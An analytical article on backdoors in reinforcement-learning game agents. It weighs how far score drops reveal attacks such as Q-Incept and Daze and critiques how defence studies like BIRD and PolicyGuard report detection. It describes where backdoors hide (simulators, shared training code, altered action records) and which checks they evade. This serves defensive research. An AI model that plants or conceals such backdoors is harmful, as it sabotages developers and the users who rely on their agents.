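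A small loss can also be noticeable. Q-Incept on Breakout is one of the few published results that rule out an average loss above 10%, yet of the 16 combinations of attack and game in the Daze paper's Atari table, a developer would notice it most easily. A 10% margin is a sensible way to judge how much an attack reduces performance, but a developer compares a loss with the usual spread of scores. A 10% loss is five standard deviations of the clean scores on Breakout and about a quarter of one on Pacman.

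### What the developer would need to know

All of this assumes that the developer knows how clean agents score. That is a strong assumption.

A developer could compare the agent's score with those of their own earlier agents, but these may have the same backdoor. Daze is hidden in the simulator, and Rathbun and colleagues note that this leaves the victim no clean data to use as a baseline. TrojanentRL is hidden in a software component, and Vyas and colleagues stress that every agent trained with that component inherits the backdoor, even after retraining from scratch. The developer would then be comparing backdoored agents with each other, and the score would not look unusual.

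A developer could also compare the agent's score with published ones, but these depend heavily on the setup. Three studies of defences, discussed below, report average scores of 298, 445 and 23 for backdoored Breakout agents when the trigger is absent. Differences in training or in how the researchers count points presumably explain this, but none of the three averages would be a safe baseline for someone else's agent.

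Published standard deviations are also rough estimates. The clean σ on Breakout comes from five agents, so its true value could be as high as 27 points. The 5% line would then drop to about 432, and 11% of Q-Incept's agents would fall below it instead of 60%.

The developer also has to play enough games. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a study of a defence that monitors an agent's choice of actions, reports a standard deviation of 125 points for backdoored agents on Breakout over 1,000 games. If that is the spread from game to game, an average over ten games is uncertain by about 40 points, twice the loss the developer is trying to detect. The 83% chance that a clean agent outscores a Q-Incept agent would then fall to roughly 63%.

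Finally, the bell curve is a guess, and five agents are too few to check its shape. The percentages below 1% in the table depend on the curve's far ends. With the individual scores, one could skip the formula and count the pairs, out of 25 possible, in which the clean agent scores higher.

### Developers who train several agents and keep the best

Many developers train several agents and deploy the one with the highest score. If the training setup is compromised, all of the agents are backdoored, and choosing the best one hides some of the drop in score. The best of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For agents backdoored with Q-Incept on Breakout, that works out to 479 points, slightly more than the clean average of 476.5, so a developer who compared the best of five with a published average would see nothing wrong.

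The fair comparison is with the best of five clean agents, and there the two games change places.

| What the developer compares | Breakout | Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one clean agent beats one Q-Incept agent | 83% | 75% |
| Chance that the best of five clean agents beats the best of five Q-Incept agents | 73% | 99% |
| Chance that one Q-Incept agent falls below the 5% line | 60% | 0.6% |
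| Chance that the average of five Q-Incept agents falls below the 5% line for such averages | 94% | 48% |

Picking the best agent raises the score more for whichever group varies more. On Breakout the backdoored agents vary more, so the gap between the best clean agent and the best backdoored agent shrinks to about 8 points. On Pacman the clean agents vary more, and their best of five would average about 904 points, against 559 for Q-Incept. However, few developers would know what the best of five clean agents should score.

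A developer who has already trained five agents can check the average score of all five before discarding four. This requires no extra training and raises the chance of noticing Q-Incept on Pacman from under 1% to about 50% (last row).

Only one of the five agents might be backdoored, perhaps because the developer downloaded it. If it scored like the others, a developer choosing the highest scorer would pick it 20% of the time. A Q-Incept agent would score highest about 7% of the time on Breakout and 1% on Pacman, so choosing by score would offer weak protection. On Frogger, where Daze's agents outscore clean ones by 99 points on average, a single Daze agent would score highest 53% of the time.

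Choosing the best-performing agent can also remove a backdoor by accident. In the Car Racing results for TrojDRL, the only agent that drove well was probably the one on which the attack had failed. A developer who kept that agent would have discarded the ones with working backdoors.

### What the score leaves out

Two agents with equal scores can differ in the rewards they trained on, the actions they choose and what happens inside their networks.

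The rewards are the easiest to check. The range check that Rathbun and colleagues describe needs only one impossible reward, such as the +6 on Q\*bert, to expose the unlimited versions of SleeperNets and TrojDRL. The check requires the training record, so someone who downloads a finished agent can't use it. It also misses Q-Incept and Daze, which produce no impossible rewards.

Q-Incept changes some of the actions in the stored record after the episode ends, so the record no longer matches what the agent did in the game. A separate log of the moves that the game carried out would show the mismatch. Rathbun and colleagues recommend guarding against Daze by using simulators whose code the developer can read, but they warn that the attack's disturbances resemble the random variation that developers often add on purpose.

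Action patterns can differ even when the trigger is absent. Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoored agent has to shift its action probabilities slightly to make sure the backdoor will work, and they measure this shift at every step:

drift = ½ × sum over actions of ((p − μ) / s)²

Here p is the probability the agent gives to an action, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean play. If clean play gives "right" an average probability of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, giving it 0.50 adds ½ × 2², or 2, to an agent's drift. In Breakout, such a shift need not lower the score. The method flags an agent if its average drift and share of unusual steps together exceed the level that 95% of clean runs stay below.

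This method also has a baseline problem, because clean agents trained from different seeds play differently. A baseline built from a single clean agent could therefore make the next clean agent look suspicious. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on clean baselines and may need recalibrating when conditions change. They leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work.

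Other methods examine activity inside the network. In *BIRD*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) found that the true trigger and an imperfect reconstruction of it strongly activated many of the same neurons, which suggests that a backdoor works through a few shortcuts from the trigger to the action. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) presents a detector for triggers that look like an ordinary part of the game. It checks for abnormal neuron activity while the agent plays. A developer who can only watch the agent play cannot see this activity.

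### How defence studies score themselves

In detection research, the chance that a clean agent outscores a backdoored one is called the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ordinary game score therefore detects Q-Incept with an AUC of about 0.83 on Breakout and 0.75 on Pacman. Yu and colleagues report AUCs above 0.90 for their drift measure on four Atari games, but they don't make clear whether the trigger was on the screen during that test.

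Other AUCs measure how well a defence detects a backdoor in action, whereas the developer wants to know whether an agent might have one. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) presents a defence that judges single time steps while the agent plays. Against Q-Incept on Breakout, it has an AUC of 0.864, catches 79.6% of backdoored steps and raises false alarms on 9.7% of normal ones. Guo and Huang drew their test steps evenly from normal and backdoored play, but real triggers are rare. If the trigger appeared for 10 steps in a game of 1,500, the defence would catch about 8 of them and raise about 145 false alarms.

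An agent's return can reveal a backdoor if someone first finds the conditions that make the return collapse. BIRD tries to find them by searching for a pattern that maximises the agent's own estimate of its future reward, on the theory that a poisoned agent's estimate is high when the trigger appears. It then runs the agent in the game with that pattern on the screen and flags the agent if its return falls by at least 90% of the maximum possible difference. This threshold assumes a well-trained agent, because a poor agent's return has less room to fall.

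Chen, Guo and colleagues tested this on five clean and five backdoored agents in each setting, and report the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

With ten agents, F1 can take few values, so a reader can often work out from the score how many agents were caught and how many were wrongly flagged. An F1 of 0.909 on Q\*bert means BIRD caught all five backdoored agents and wrongly flagged one clean one. In the robot contest You Shall Not Pass, the F1 was 0.667, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten agents.

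In the Space Invaders variations, Chen, Guo and colleagues changed the trigger and trained new backdoored agents each time, but kept the same five clean agents. The F1 was 1.0 for the standard trigger, 0.909 for a circle and 0.833 for a 5-by-5 square, which correspond to zero, one and two false alarms. BIRD tests each agent separately, so its result for a clean agent should not change when the backdoored agents do. The difference probably comes from chance in the search for a pattern, so a developer with one agent would want to run the search several times.

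Most studies of backdoor removal report the agent's return with and without the trigger, before and after the defence. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a defence that searches for damaging inputs and, when it detects one during play, simulates alternative moves and picks the best. *Plan2Cleanse* and *BehaviorGuard* both re-ran BIRD on Breakout. "Recovered" below is the share of the trigger's damage that BIRD undid.

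| Study | Before: no trigger | Before: trigger | After BIRD: no trigger | After BIRD: trigger | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Guo and colleagues | 298 | 8.0 | 320 | 269 | 90% |
| Yu and colleagues | 445.3 | 33.1 | 478.2 | 404.0 | 90% |
| Chen, Chin and colleagues | 22.93 | 16.25 | 19.90 | 19.90 | 55% |

In the last row the trigger did little damage, so a loss of three points counts heavily against the defence. BIRD's two scores in that row match to the last digit, including a standard deviation of 0.04. Its two scores on Pong also match, as do another defence's scores on both games. Either the trigger had no effect after these defences, or someone copied one set of results into the other.

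The deviations aren't comparable either. For backdoored Breakout agents without the trigger, they are 12% of the average in the first study, 28% in the second and under 1% in the third. Chen, Guo and colleagues say their deviation is the spread across five agents, which is what a developer needs to know.

None of these return tables includes agents that never had a backdoor, so they can't show whether a repaired agent plays like a clean one. They also leave out the attack success rate after the defence. An agent that still froze briefly whenever the trigger appeared could keep most of its Breakout score and count as repaired. Return can also rise for reasons other than repair. In Yu and colleagues' tests of SHINE, a defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent, the retrained Breakout agent averaged 505.5 points without the trigger and 570.9 with it, so it regained 130% of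 the return lost to the attack. Some of that gain must be extra skill from the additional training.

The evidence on SHINE is also inconsistent. Chen, Chin and colleagues used SHINE's official code and corresponded with its first author, but could not match its published performance and left it out of their comparison.

A defence's results against one attack may not carry over to another. When Yu and colleagues limited the attacker to rewards within the game's normal range, average recovery fell from 88% to 64% for BIRD and from 107% to 72% for SHINE, while their own method stayed above 100%. Rathbun and colleagues found that some triggers defeat defences that work well against other triggers, so a defence's high score applies only to the kinds of trigger tested.
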